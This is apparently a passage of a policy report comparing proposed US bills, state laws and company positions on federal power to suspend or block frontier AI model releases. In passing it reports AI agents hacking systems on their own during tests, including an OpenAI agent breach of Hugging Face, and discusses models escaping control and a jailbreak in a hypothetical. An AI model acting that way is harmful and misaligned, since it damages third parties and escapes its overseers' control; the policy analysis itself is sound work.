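Since July, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would settle who can stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. None had passed by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of that month.

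Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and six companies have made promises to the White House. Neither the laws nor the promises let an official block a release, which is the main thing the federal bills would change.

### An emergency power for the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, they had published a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, only seven weeks earlier.

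The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer would not need permission to release one, but would have to publish a report on its risks by the day of release. Larger companies would have more duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines the largest as those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These companies would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

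The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows an order to apply only to particular users or uses, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. With this power, Howard Lutnick could have stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering security questions in June and left it available for other uses. The table shows the latest date for each step if he had used the power on June 12.

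| Step | Latest date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lutnick issues a provisional order | June 12 |
| Anthropic applies for a hearing | June 22 |
| Commerce decides after the hearing | July 22 |
| The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it | July 27 |
| A final order issued on July 22 lapses, unless Commerce renews it | October 20 |

Anthropic would have had much more protection than it got. Lutnick would have had to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger left no time for that. At the hearing, Commerce would have had to share everything it relied on and show that the evidence supported the order.

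But no judge could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The real controls lasted 18 days, so Commerce could have imposed and lifted them under this bill without a court reviewing whether the evidence was good enough. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Commerce could renew a final order every 90 days indefinitely, with fresh findings each time.

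The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, but suggests that Congress could be allowed to override its use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary only has to send Congress a copy of each order within three days.

The bill would also make the new procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that broke this rule. This would help a company in OpenAI's position in June, though a company willing to go along with an informal request would probably not sue over it.

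The clause has a larger gap because it applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the official's reason. Lutnick's stated reason for using export controls in June was that foreign military intelligence might obtain Anthropic's models. A future secretary could use export controls again, give the same reason and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply. Congress could close the gap by applying the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do.

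Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that her new version sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents.

### Which cyberattacks count as catastrophic

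Under the July text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, including a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or another serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

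The single-incident rule suits biological weapons better than hacking. Suppose a model helps criminals carry out 5,000 separate ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each. The total damage is $5 billion, but each incident is far below the threshold, so Commerce could not act. It could act if the model seemed likely to help someone write a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that did the same damage in a single incident. The sponsors' June draft did not include the rule, so they either chose it deliberately or copied it from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the rule's absence as one of the differences between that draft and state law.

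The bill is also unclear about whether a model's help with a weapon counts as uplift when other public models offer the same help. Help counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued that any help from Fable 5 was also available from Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. But the bill's exception for public information covers only information from "a source other than a foundation model", so Commerce could reply that Congress meant to ignore what other models can do. The sponsors should settle this, because comparable open-weight models now reach the public within months.

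The bill would also not cover a smaller model that turned out to be excellent at hacking, because a new under secretary for AI security could raise the 10²⁶ computing threshold but not lower it.

### Approval, inspectors and a shutdown switch

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and Transformer reports that it would require developers to get approval, in effect a licence, before they release an advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can go on sale unless Commerce justifies stopping it, whereas an approval rule would keep it off the market until the regulator approves it. A deadline for decisions would therefore matter as much as the safety standard.

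Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for this kind of rule, under which the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would stop unsafe models and let safer ones through. The think tank considers this simpler than licensing private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry that Congress would have to build from scratch. But it warns that a testing requirement will be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

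The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and were still taking comments on the text. Under the outline, developers would have to write safety frameworks and report incidents, and the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs cited the summer's break-ins during tests.

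Transformer reports that the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could see models long before release, including models a company uses only internally and might never submit to the voluntary review. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, and models' hacking skills are improving much faster than that.

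In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also argued for independent monitors inside AI companies, calling them one of the most promising ideas and saying that Congress should require them everywhere.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, focuses on what happens after release. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would depend on whether the system "can cause catastrophic harm", which seems easier to prove than an imminent risk.

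Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off a model within hours, so the technical duty to be able to shut down models would change little for companies that run their models on their own servers. But if the duty applied to open-weight models without an exception, it would effectively ban the release of the most powerful ones, because nobody can shut down downloaded copies.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another plan. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That month, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to let states add their own rules and to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat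 on theAsenate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

The annual defence bill could pass sooner than any of these because Congress treats it as essential. But the amendment DiMolfetta described concerns CISA's role in the CVE list of known software flaws, which would help to fix them but does not address model releases.

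### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

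California's law covers hacking more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. It counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, but it lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those a model might help to build. The law therefore clearly covers a model that attacks a power grid by itself, but it may not cover one that gives a criminal exploits to use against the same grid, even if the damage is identical. New York's law largely follows California's.

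States may also never learn of some break-ins. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that their laws define critical safety incidents partly by actual harm, such as death, injury or lost property. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report under a law like California's. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it caused harm.

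California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This difference matters more for hacking than for most other dangers, because an intruder may have copied a company's data and left by the time the company learns of the intrusion two weeks later.

None of the three laws lets a state official stop a release. A developer could accurately report that its new model is very good at hacking into hospital networks, publish the report and start selling the model the same day. The state can punish the developer for hiding the risk or for breaking the promises in its own safety framework, so the release would be illegal if the framework ruled it out. But the developer writes the framework and can change it before the release, as long as it publishes a justification.

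These duties are still useful because they let customers compare developers, researchers challenge weak tests, and employees point to a written promise when a manager wants to skip a step. But they work slowly, mostly by making companies worry about their reputation or a later lawsuit, so an official who thinks a model will help attackers next week needs a different power.

### What the companies want

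OpenAI wants one national standard in place of different state laws. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, has proposed that California, New York and Illinois pass similar laws and that Congress then adopt their common rules for the whole country, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. If this happens, California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 could shape federal law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects those decisions to have effects around the world.

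OpenAI also published a blueprint in June under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the plan would get its force from legal liability for severe harm, which OpenAI states as a principle but does not turn into a workable standard. Under this plan, OpenAI would have had to share GPT-5.6 with testers but could have launched it to everyone on June 26.

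Gao reports that Anthropic supports compulsory testing, independent evaluation and even a federal power to block high-risk models. It opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. This support is compatible with its complaint in June about the federal order under which it lost two models, because it complained about missing evidence and process, which a good statute could require.

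Google prefers a lighter system. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. He also proposes updating existing laws to deal with harms from particular uses, such as harm to children.

Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued through an open-weight alliance against early restrictions on models themselves. They say open models increase competition and help cyber defenders, and Gao notes that they warn restrictions could give a few closed developers a monopoly. They also have the most to lose from an approval rule, because a company that wants to publish parameters cannot offer a restricted version while it waits, as a company that sells access to a closed model can.

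All four positions match the companies' commercial interests fairly well. They may still be right, but the match is a reason to judge each plan by what it would do to a dangerous model.

### What six companies promised in September

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities made more specific promises. Duball reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and a board-level committee to review reports on these controls.

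On cyber risk, the commitment mainly addresses models that break into systems on their own, as several did during tests this summer. It does little about customers who use a model to hack. It also does not set a waiting period before release or a level of hacking ability that would block a model's release.

The White House did not announce a way to enforce the promises. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start".

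Private lawsuits may put more pressure on the companies. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. The SAFE AI Act would rule out that defence in future cases, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer.

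### One model under each scheme

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, is a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations by one of the largest developers. Without safeguards, it can take over a small company's network by itself. Its safeguards make it refuse to do this, but a tester has found a narrow jailbreak. The developer still wants to release it to the public on April 14, 2027, and officials are worried.

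The table shows how each proposal would apply if it were in force. A FRONTIER Act order would cover Heron and any later models trained largely on its answers. The order would bind only the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, so it would not stop a Chinese company that had copied Heron independently.

| Scheme | What the developer must do first | What officials could do | Likely result on April 14 |
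|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review, as now | Nothing, though it can offer up to 30 days' access | Ask for a delay, or use another law such as export controls | On sale, unless the developer agrees to wait or Commerce steps in |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a risk report; keep a licensed outside assessor | Suspend or restrict Heron for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days | On sale, unless Commerce can point to a likely $1 billion attack or more than 50 casualties |
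| MONITOR Act | Get federal approval | Withhold approval | Off sale until the regulator agrees |
| SAFE AI Act | Write a safety framework; admit government evaluators | Stop Heron if it poses a serious and immediate danger | Probably on sale, with evaluators aware of the jailbreak |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make sure it can slow or shut Heron down | Order a slowdown or shutdown if Heron can cause catastrophic harm | On sale, but Homeland Security could switch it off |
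| Senate negotiators' draft | Meet a duty of care | Block Heron as unsafe | Depends on how officials judge the jailbreak |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fine the developer for breaking its duties | On sale, with the risks on record |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Let CAISI evaluate Heron | Report the results, but not block Heron | On sale |
| Joint Commitment | Keep its promises on controls and outside evaluation | Nothing under the commitment itself | On sale |
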